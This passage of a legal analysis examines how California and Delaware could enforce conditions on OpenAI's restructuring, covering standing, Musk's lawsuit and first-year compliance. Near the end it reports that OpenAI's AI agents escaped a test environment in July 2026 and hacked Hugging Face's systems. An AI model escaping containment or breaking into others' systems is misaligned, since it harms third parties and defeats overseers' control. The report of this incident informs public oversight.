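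Delaware made this ground harder to use when it amended section 144 in 2025. A board can now protect a conflicted deal by having informed directors without a conflict approve it. If most of the board has a conflict, the approval must come from a committee of at least two directors without one. Kolter could not form that committee alone. The second Foundation-only director whom the states required would strengthen oversight, but by making the committee possible could also help the board approve a sale and shield it from challenge.

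That protection would depend on the two directors being disinterested. A state could look for stock, consulting fees, promised jobs or close ties to the buyer. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, told CalMatters that the structure had "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to San Jose Inside. But a court would need evidence that a particular conflict affected a particular vote.

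A finding of carelessness would be easier for OpenAI to avoid. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of Trans Union at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a short oral presentation. The Foundation could hire bankers, lawyers and safety experts, hold several meetings and keep careful minutes. It took some of these steps before rejecting Musk's bid in February 2025.

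A state's broadest argument would rest on the Foundation's mission. *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) is a helpful precedent in California. A nonprofit leased its hospital to a commercial operator and planned to spend the rent on neighborhood clinics. The Court of Appeal held that a charity set up to run a hospital could not abandon that work for clinics, however worthwhile. An attorney general could similarly argue that the Foundation cannot satisfy its mission by giving up control of OpenAI Group and spending the proceeds on medical research.

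The Foundation would answer that its mission is much broader than running a hospital, and that a safer or better-funded owner could serve it. It could also point to paragraph 2, in which California accepted that the board might one day give up the Class N stock. The state would probably lose if the directors had an honest and well-documented case for the sale, but it would have a much better chance if they had treated the sale as an ordinary investment decision and barely discussed its effect on safety.

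A trial on these questions could take a year or more, so the first serious dispute would be over a preliminary injunction, which pauses a deal until the court decides the case. In Delaware, the state would have to show that it had a reasonable probability of winning, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that this harm outweighed the harm of delay. California courts similarly weigh the likelihood of success and the harm to each side.

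The Foundation's loss of control over OpenAI Group is a good example of irreparable harm, since no later payment could restore its say over a model that the buyer had already released. But the investors' losses could also be very large. If a buyer offered 30 percent more than the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the premium would be about $256 billion. The Foundation's stake is 22.3 percent, so other holders would receive roughly $199 billion of that. They would tell the judge that even a short delay could make the deal fall through.

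### The Hershey case

The closest precedent comes from Pennsylvania. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a charitable trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods, and the company's stock made up more than half of the trust's assets. That July, news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer for the company so they could diversify the trust's holdings.

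Many employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a new owner would close local plants. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, was running for governor. He asked the county's Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, to stop the trustees from committing to a sale without the court's approval. The court granted a preliminary injunction in early September, about six weeks after the plan became public.

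The trustees appealed and lost. The Commonwealth Court held that even when trustees clearly have a power, the attorney general can ask whether they are using it in a way that harms the public. That same week, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, ending the sale. Fisher never had to prove at a full trial that selling would breach the trust.

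It is doubtful that Fisher helped the charity. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from movements in Hershey's share price that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, of which roughly $850 million belonged to the trust. Fisher had protected a town at some cost to the schoolchildren the trust was supposed to serve. An elected attorney general may care more about jobs and headquarters than about a charity's beneficiaries, and California did negotiate a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

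The argument against a sale would be stronger for OpenAI than for Hershey in one important respect, because the Foundation's mission concerns the technology that OpenAI Group develops. Controlling the company is therefore a way to carry out that mission as well as a source of money. Hershey's school needed income, which it could have earned from any sensible investments. Jennings or Bonta could base the argument for keeping control on the charity's own purpose, without relying on the interests of a town.

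In other respects OpenAI would be in a stronger position than Hershey's trustees. The Foundation is a corporation, and Delaware's business judgment rule protects its directors, while courts have traditionally held trustees to stricter standards. Fisher could also go to a local court that had continuing responsibility for the trust, but no court supervises the Foundation in this way. A Pennsylvania decision also does not bind judges in Delaware or California.

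Within two months of the ruling, Pennsylvania's legislature required charitable trustees in Hershey's position to give the attorney general 60 days' notice before giving up control of a company. If he challenged the sale, the trustees would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it was necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust, or to protect the trust's charitable purpose. The OpenAI conditions give the states about a third of that time and do not require the Foundation to prove that a sale is necessary.

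## Whether anyone else could enforce them

If both attorneys general chose not to sue, anyone else who wanted to enforce the conditions would need standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Charity law gives few people that right. The Foundation exists to benefit everyone, so without a limit anyone could sue it. The table lists the plaintiffs most likely to try.

| Possible plaintiff | Claim | Likely court | Main obstacle |
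|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to the nonprofit | Breach of charitable trust | State or federal court in California | Proof that the gift created a trust |
| Stockholder of OpenAI Group | Failure to balance profit and mission | Delaware Court of Chancery | Minimum shareholding |
| Current Foundation director | Breach of duty by other directors | Delaware Court of Chancery | Little incentive to sue colleagues |
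| Former Foundation director | Breach of duty by other directors | Delaware Court of Chancery | Probable loss of standing on leaving |
| Person acting in California's name | Breach of charitable trust | California Superior Court | The attorney general's permission |
| Member of the public | Breach of the California memorandum | San Francisco Superior Court | No clear right under the contract |
| Advocacy group | Unfair competition | San Francisco Superior Court | Proof of lost money or property |

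### Donors and Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California in August 2024, more than a year before the states finalized their conditions. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open-source its technology, and that OpenAI had violated both conditions.

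In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's standing depended on the same question, because without a trust he had no right to challenge the plan. The judge indicated that if there was a trust, she would be inclined to stop the company from escaping the nonprofit's control. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

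In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject Musk's claim without a trial, arguing that he lacked standing because he had not made the cash donations himself. He had first given through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor owns the money and gives it away on the donor's advice. OpenAI also argued that even a direct donor cannot enforce a charitable trust.

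Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she relied on three authorities for donors' standing under California law:

- *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which the California Supreme Court ended the attorney general's monopoly and let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, sue.
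- *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a state appeals court let a donor sue over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery after the university failed to appoint a qualified professor.
- The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* (2012), an influential summary of trust law, which lists the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Musk did not lose standing by donating through intermediaries. Nobody had identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass his money on to OpenAI. The terms of his gifts were less clear, so the judge left them for trial. In September 2017 Musk had emailed the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was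 still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. A jury could have read the two emails together as setting a condition, although neither was a signed gift agreement.

The jury did not reach that question because it decided unanimously on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Musk had three years to bring his claims, so he had to show that he did not know enough to sue before August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found he was aware of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. According to the January order, Altman had already sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

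The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said in court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). So they did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. The verdict did not overturn the January ruling that donors can have standing, but a single trial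 judge made that ruling, and other courts are free to disagree.

Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the plans. Even if he won on timing, OpenAI could still ask the appeals court to rule that donors have no standing.

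Musk's defeat would not necessarily prevent another donor from challenging a later sale. If the Foundation gave up control in 2027, a donor could argue that this was a new breach with its own three-year deadline for suing. OpenAI would probably answer that any departure from the original terms happened years earlier. The donor would also need evidence that the gift came with terms the sale violated, and someone who just wrote a check would probably have none. Even a successful donor would be enforcing only the terms of the gift, because the right to 21 days' notice belongs to the states.

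### Stockholders and the 2 percent rule

OpenAI Group's stockholders can sue its directors, but Delaware restricts suits over the directors' balancing duty. Under section 367 of the state's corporation law, the plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million.

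At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and assuming every share is worth the same, the 2 percent of OpenAI Group needed to sue is worth about $17 billion. Reaching that minimum would take 171 investors with $100 million each. If the company listed its shares at the same valuation, one person with $2 million of stock, or about 0.00023 percent of the company, could sue. A listing would give many employees and ordinary investors a right that only a few very large holders have now.

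Few of these stockholders would want to sue on behalf of the mission. An investor who thought the company had delayed a profitable model for too long could sue under the same section, claiming that the directors had given stockholders' interests too little weight. Either suit would be hard to win, because section 365 protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

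The Foundation owns enough stock to sue. Its 22.3 percent stake is eleven times the minimum and was worth about $190 billion at the March valuation. Its directors have a legal duty to the mission, but most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have to vote to sue themselves. The Foundation can also dismiss OpenAI Group's directors without going to court, and if it had not done that, it would be unlikely to sue them.

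Section 367 covers only the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a single share could still claim that the directors had violated the certificate, for example by completing a merger without the Foundation's written approval. A stockholder might also be able to bring such a claim over the mission-only safety rule, because the certificate replaces balancing with a stricter duty on those decisions. OpenAI Group could reply that the rule is just a special way of balancing, so the 2 percent minimum still applies. The question is untested, and it matters a great deal while a 2 percent stake is worth $17 billion.

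Most such claims would be derivative, meaning the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Before filing one, a stockholder must ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless. None of these suits would enforce the California memorandum, because stockholders are not parties to it.

### Directors who disagree with the board

A Foundation director would make a better plaintiff than most stockholders. Directors see the board's papers, know whether the board discussed the mission, and owe their duty to the charity. A director who sits only on the Foundation's board, such as Kolter, could challenge a sale without suing over his own decisions at OpenAI Group.

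California protects directors who sue other directors for breaching their duties. Debra Turner brought such a suit while she was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity. While the case was pending, the board did not re-elect her, and lower courts held that she lost standing when she lost her seat. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the suit after leaving, because otherwise a board could end a lawsuit by getting rid of the director who brought it.

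The decision in *Turner* does not help directors who leave before they sue. Those who left OpenAI's board after dismissing Altman in 2023, for example, could not use it to start a case now.

The ruling also may not apply to the Foundation. The court was interpreting statutes for charities organized under California law, including section 5142 of the Corporations Code, which lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and under the internal affairs doctrine the law of a corporation's home state usually governs disputes among its directors. A director could point out that Gonzalez Rogers cited section 5142 when she first considered Musk's standing, even though OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI would resist that argument; in its May 2025 letter to Bonta, it referred to the "purported inapplicability" of the doctrine but did not argue the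 point in detail.

Delaware law gives directors less power to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director of an ordinary company could not bring a derivative suit merely as a director, because stockholders could already do so. The Foundation has no stockholders, but members of a Delaware nonprofit can bring similar suits. Under the Foundation's original bylaws, the directors were the members. If that rule is still in place, a sitting director could probably sue as a member.

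But a director whom the others voted out would stop being a member. Delaware generally requires derivative plaintiffs to keep their stake in the corporation until the case ends, so any suit the director had brought would probably end too. The other directors could then stop a challenge to a sale by removing the colleague who brought it. *Turner* prevents this in California.

### Suing in the state's name

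An attorney general can authorize a private person, called a relator, to bring a case in the state's name. Section 5142 lists relators among the people who can sue over a breach of charitable trust. In California, the applicant gives the attorney general a proposed complaint and explains why the case should proceed. If the attorney general agrees, the relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it and can end it.

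This could help an attorney general's office that wanted to challenge a sale but did not have enough lawyers. A well-funded advocacy group could supply them, and OpenAI could not easily object that the group had no standing, because the state would be the plaintiff. It would not help if the attorney general had decided the sale was acceptable.

Anyone can ask an attorney general to act, and OpenAI's critics have done so repeatedly. A week after Musk lost his case, EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta a letter citing it and asking his office to investigate OpenAI, according to ArcaMax. Such a petition can draw attention to evidence, but it gives the petitioners no right to a decision, or to an explanation if the attorney general refuses.

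### Rights under the California memorandum

Someone who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee sued the payroll company that her employer had hired, claiming that it had miscalculated her wages. The California Supreme Court said that an outsider must show three things:

1. The contract would in fact benefit the outsider.
2. Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and not just something they knew would happen.
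3. Letting the outsider sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

Goonewardene lost. Her employer had hired ADP to make its own payroll easier to run, and the employer could itself sue ADP if ADP did the work badly.

Members of the public would have a better argument on the second requirement than she did. Bonta entered into the memorandum "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and it refers to the Foundation's "public beneficiaries" and to charitable assets that "benefit the People of California". It is hard to see what purpose the memorandum had other than to protect the public. It also lacks the clause, common in commercial contracts, that denies rights to anyone who has not signed.

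They would probably fail the third requirement. Paragraph 23 makes the terms apply "only to the Parties", and paragraph 24 provides for disputes in which both parties accept the San Francisco court's jurisdiction. The attorney general receives the notices, hires the experts and attends the regular meetings with OpenAI. Having built the agreement around one public official, the parties are unlikely to have expected that each of 39 million Californians could enforce it, or each of about 8 billion people if the beneficiaries were "all of humanity", as Delaware describes them.

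An older case, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), supports the same conclusion. Residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money and promised to create jobs for local unemployed people. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, which were meant to improve the neighborhood as a whole and left the remedies to the government.

The family of a teenager harmed by ChatGPT might have a slightly better case. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to measures that reduce risks to "teens and others", so the family could argue that the parties had people like them in mind. But that promise is probably too vague to enforce, and the family could usually sue for negligence or a defective product instead.

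### The unfair-competition suit of November 2026

The public can also go to court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and which plaintiffs can use to stop violations of many other laws. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI Group, the Foundation, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under this law in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, an organizer of Not For Private Gain.

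Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. It argues that the companies being sued cannot control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

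The complaint names five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves;
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses people;
- deploying models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

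None of these is about who owns or controls OpenAI Group. A complete victory would restrict OpenAI far more than the states' conditions do, but it would leave the Foundation free to sell its shares or give up its Class N stock.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they can sue. California voters tightened the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organizations to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association had spent staff time helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy, and the court counted that time as a loss. The four nonprofits could point to work they did in response to the companies' conduct, as long as it was not simply preparation for the lawsuit.

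The state does not face this obstacle. California Attorney General Bonta used the same law against the Foundation and OpenAI Group that month in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He did not need to show that California had lost money, and he could seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot.

An advocacy group could try to use the Unfair Competition Law against a future sale of OpenAI Group. It would have to identify a law that the sale violated, such as California's charity supervision statute, or persuade a judge that the sale was unfair. Showing that OpenAI broke the memorandum would probably not be enough by itself, because a breach of contract is not automatically an unlawful business practice. OpenAI would object that the group was using a consumer law to avoid charity law's limits on who may sue. That objection is strong,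 because otherwise almost any organization that spent money opposing a charity's decision could sue the charity.

### The case for and against leaving it to the states

A single public enforcer makes it possible to negotiate. OpenAI accepted the conditions because the two attorneys general could promise not to sue and few other people had a plausible claim. If every donor, user and advocacy group could have challenged the recapitalization, that promise would have protected OpenAI less, and the company would have had less reason to make concessions.

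Private plaintiffs may also have motives that have little to do with the charity. Musk owned a competing AI company when he sued. OpenAI argued that his demand for more than $100 billion from the Foundation could cripple it and distort competition, PYMNTS reported. Money recovered for a breach of charitable trust normally goes back to charity, which weakens the first part of this argument. The second part is stronger, because a rival can benefit from a lawsuit that scares away investors even if the suit fails.

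The main counterargument is that the states might not act. Both attorneys general are elected, both have many other responsibilities, and an office that negotiated a deal has some reason to defend it. The day after the recapitalization closed, Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was speaking for Musk, and "hastily" is unfair because the Delaware review had lasted more than a year. But he was right that the California memorandum did not decide anyone else's claims.

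Musk's lawsuit also produced information that the states' reviews had not made public. Evidence in the case showed that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit arm after creating it in 2019. The case also revealed Brockman's private notes from 2017, including his view that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and Kolter's testimony about how often the safety committee had delayed a model. Subpoenas do not guarantee the states as much information. In his November complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his with little more than public material and redacted messages about security incidents.

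Delaware could supplement enforcement by the states by letting a Foundation director challenge a sale and stay in the case after losing their seat, without giving rivals or ordinary users any new right to sue. The California Supreme Court's reasoning in *Holt* supports such a rule. When the court widened standing in that case, it worried about harassing lawsuits from the general public, but much less about trustees, who are few and already responsible for the charity. The rule would be most useful if the Foundation had directors independent enough to use it.

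## The first year under the conditions

In October 2025 Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco, but within thirteen months Bonta had sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over safety. No court had ruled on any of the conditions by early December 2026. The evidence on how they work comes from OpenAI's transactions and appointments, its public disclosures and the two states' investigations.

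### New shares and a planned stock offering

OpenAI's largest known share issue of the year was its $122 billion funding round in March 2026. If all of the money bought new shares, the round reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.3 percent. The stake's value still rose from $130 billion to about $190 billion.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate between the recapitalization and early September. Any shares it issued in March must therefore have come from the billions the certificate already allowed. Unless those shares gave their holders a vote on directors, neither state had a right to advance notice that the Foundation's percentage stake would fall by about a seventh.

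On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. Altman had called an offering the "most likely path" for the company because it needed so much capital. OpenAI had not decided when to go ahead and said "it may be a while", according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). A confidential filing lets SEC staff comment on a draft before investors see it, so the public could not read how OpenAI described the Foundation's rights.

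The filing did not trigger the notice duty, because OpenAI could still abandon the offering and nobody had yet gained or lost control. No notice to either state under the conditions is publicly known. Not For Private Gain's organizers knew of no event by early September that would have required one. But the California memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish a notice, so either office could have received one in confidence.

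EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before selling shares to the public. In their July article about the request, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the SEC had a duty to "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI did. They were worried about investors, but disclosure would also help people who want to check whether OpenAI is meeting the states' conditions. A company selling shares to the public must describe who controls it and its dealings with insiders, and the conditions do not require OpenAI to publish this information.

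### What California confirmed about its investigation

Aguilar and Bracy also reported that the California attorney general's office had confirmed, in response to their coalition's public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI. Their article appeared on 22 July, one day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Bonta did not announce a formal investigation of that incident until September. The investigation they described therefore probably began for another reason.

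They did not say what the investigation was about. The confirmation they described does not establish that Bonta was investigating a breach of the binding commitments, although readers might think so because the investigation is mentioned right after the explanation that his decision depended on them. It could have concerned the safety of ChatGPT's users, which several states were investigating by June, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a subpoena from them. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect its customers.

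Aguilar and Bracy did not say which records the coalition had requested, or whether the office had released or refused any. California's public records law lets the attorney general withhold records of investigations, so the office may have confirmed the investigation to explain a refusal. The office could use the same exemption to keep a notice from the Foundation secret while examining it. The public may therefore learn that the state is investigating OpenAI without learning whether the Foundation has proposed to give up any of its rights.

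### Three new directors

In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain's organizers pointed out that both banks are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. OpenAI Group's board can still classify either man as independent, so the organizers asked OpenAI which directors it considers independent and what standard it uses.

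On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and has advised the US government, joined the Foundation's board. He became the Foundation's second director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board, seven weeks before the states' deadline of 28 October.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this meant that someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI recruited an outsider instead. Even EyesOnOpenAI accepted that this met the requirement, and the appointment was closer to what Not For Private Gain had wanted, which was a new director with relevant expertise.

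However, after someone new was recruited, every other director still sat on both boards. The table shows what this meant for a vote to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, assuming the Foundation's board acts by simple majority.

| After the appointments of | Foundation directors | Those also on OpenAI Group's board | Votes needed | Fewest votes needed from directors on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
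| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Christiano's appointment only reversed the effect of the two July appointments. A vote to dismiss the company's directors needs at least four people who sit on both boards, as it did at the recapitalization. If OpenAI had moved one of its original directors and kept the board at eight, three of them would have been enough. The states required a number of separate directors rather than a proportion, so OpenAI can offset the requirement by enlarging the board.

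Christiano's presence could still matter, because he and Kolter could now form the two-person committee needed to approve a deal in which most of the board has a conflict of interest.

EyesOnOpenAI suggested that OpenAI appointed Christiano for public relations, because the announcement came during an uproar over the company's safety practices. The timing is poor evidence of that motive, since OpenAI had to fill the position by late October anyway. His influence will depend on whether he gets information and staff, and little public evidence exists about either.

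### Promises that outsiders could not check

In early September, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on the 20 conditions it had identified in the states' documents. It rated a condition "presumed compliant" when it had no sign of a breach but little or no public evidence of compliance.

| Rating | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's power over the board |
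| Presumed compliant | 8 | Approval of listed acts; meetings with the states; 21 days' notice |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; independent majority at OpenAI Group |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | Committees of independent directors; second Foundation-only director; annual report |

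After nearly a year, a group of lawyers and advocates who had followed the matter closely could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the conditions. They had to presume that OpenAI was following others, including the approval and notice conditions most relevant to a sale.

The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" are suspicions more than findings. For example, the certificate contains the mission-only safety rule, but the organizers doubted compliance because of safety failures during the year. A failure can show that a decision was bad without showing that directors considered profit in making it.

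Their evidence on staffing is stronger. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and still had no chief executive in September. Its known hires worked on grants and general operations, not on overseeing the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's supervisory role. Still, the description was strange, because a Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

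Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum calls for "fully public reports at least annually" from OpenAI Group on progress toward the mission. If the year began at the recapitalization, the first report was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI Group had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and none was publicly known by early December.

OpenAI could argue that its annual report is not late, because the memorandum sets no date and companies often publish such reports some months after the year they cover. The states could settle the question by giving OpenAI a deadline. If OpenAI Group continues to publish nothing, the omission may become the easiest breach to prove, because the states can confirm that a public report is missing without a subpoena.

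The report's contents could cause more disagreement than its date. Not For Private Gain's organizers wanted it to cover eight topics, including when the safety committee had used its powers and whether those powers would survive a stock market listing. But paragraph 17 requires only that the reports demonstrate progress toward the mission. OpenAI Group could describe its medical research and charitable grants, leave out all of those topics, and argue that it had complied.

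The regular meetings with California's attorney general are also private, and it is not publicly known whether any took place. Paragraph 18 only requires OpenAI's representatives to be available, so the office would normally have to ask for a meeting. By the end of September, Bonta was using a subpoena to get information about OpenAI's safety, which suggests that he had not learned enough from any meetings. He may also have wanted documents he could use in court, which an informal meeting would not provide.

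### EyesOnOpenAI's report card

EyesOnOpenAI, an advocacy coalition, published an *OpenAI Report Card* on the first anniversary of the conditions. The coalition judged OpenAI by the purpose of the conditions as well as their wording. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also served the company.

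Its best new evidence concerned conflicts of interest, and much of it came from Musk's lawsuit:

- About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares.
- OpenAI was discussing buying power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman's stake was worth about $1.7 billion.
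- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a company that OpenAI counts among its business partners.

None of these relationships is necessarily a breach. Under paragraph 16, OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it may still do business with companies in which its directors own shares. The important question is whether those directors stayed out of the decisions. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is robust or whether anyone followed it.

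EyesOnOpenAI's argument about safety is less careful. It wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but in its longer explanation it described closures over about two years. OpenAI disbanded two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the conditions existed. The later closures of the Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams are more relevant, although no condition requires OpenAI to keep a particular team.

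The coalition also criticized OpenAI for removing safety from its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. But the California memorandum defines the mission by the October 2025 wording of the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission after that date, so dropping the word does not appear to be a breach.

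OpenAI says the Foundation controls the business and keeps the mission at its center, as Taylor wrote when the recapitalization closed. Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had delayed models partly supports this. OpenAI also announced new safeguards in August 2026 and slowed some of its training. It wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom to support a stronger state safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. EyesOnOpenAI replied that the company's reforms were still voluntary and that it had not yet shown it was carrying them out.

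The coalition is right that formal compliance with the director requirement has done little to separate the boards. But its evidence does not show that the Foundation allowed something the conditions required it to stop. The safety committee's records from the summer of 2026 would be much better evidence on that point.

### The hack and the safety committee

The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after agents crashed one of its internal servers. It realized its models were responsible for the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

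The safety committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee could have used its broader authority over safety to demand better monitoring or a pause in the tests, but only if someone had told it about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain's organizers did not know whether anyone had. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

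The California memorandum does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents to the state, apart from general updates for the regular meetings. The 21-day notice rule covers moving OpenAI's headquarters to Texas, but not safety incidents such as a model escaping.

### Two subpoenas and a lawsuit

By the autumn, both attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. Earlier that year, on 6 April, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had asked them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

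California acted first. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that he wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed. On 2 November, Baker reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served an investigative subpoena after the hack. A subpoena demands evidence without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it did not commit Jennings to a lawsuit.

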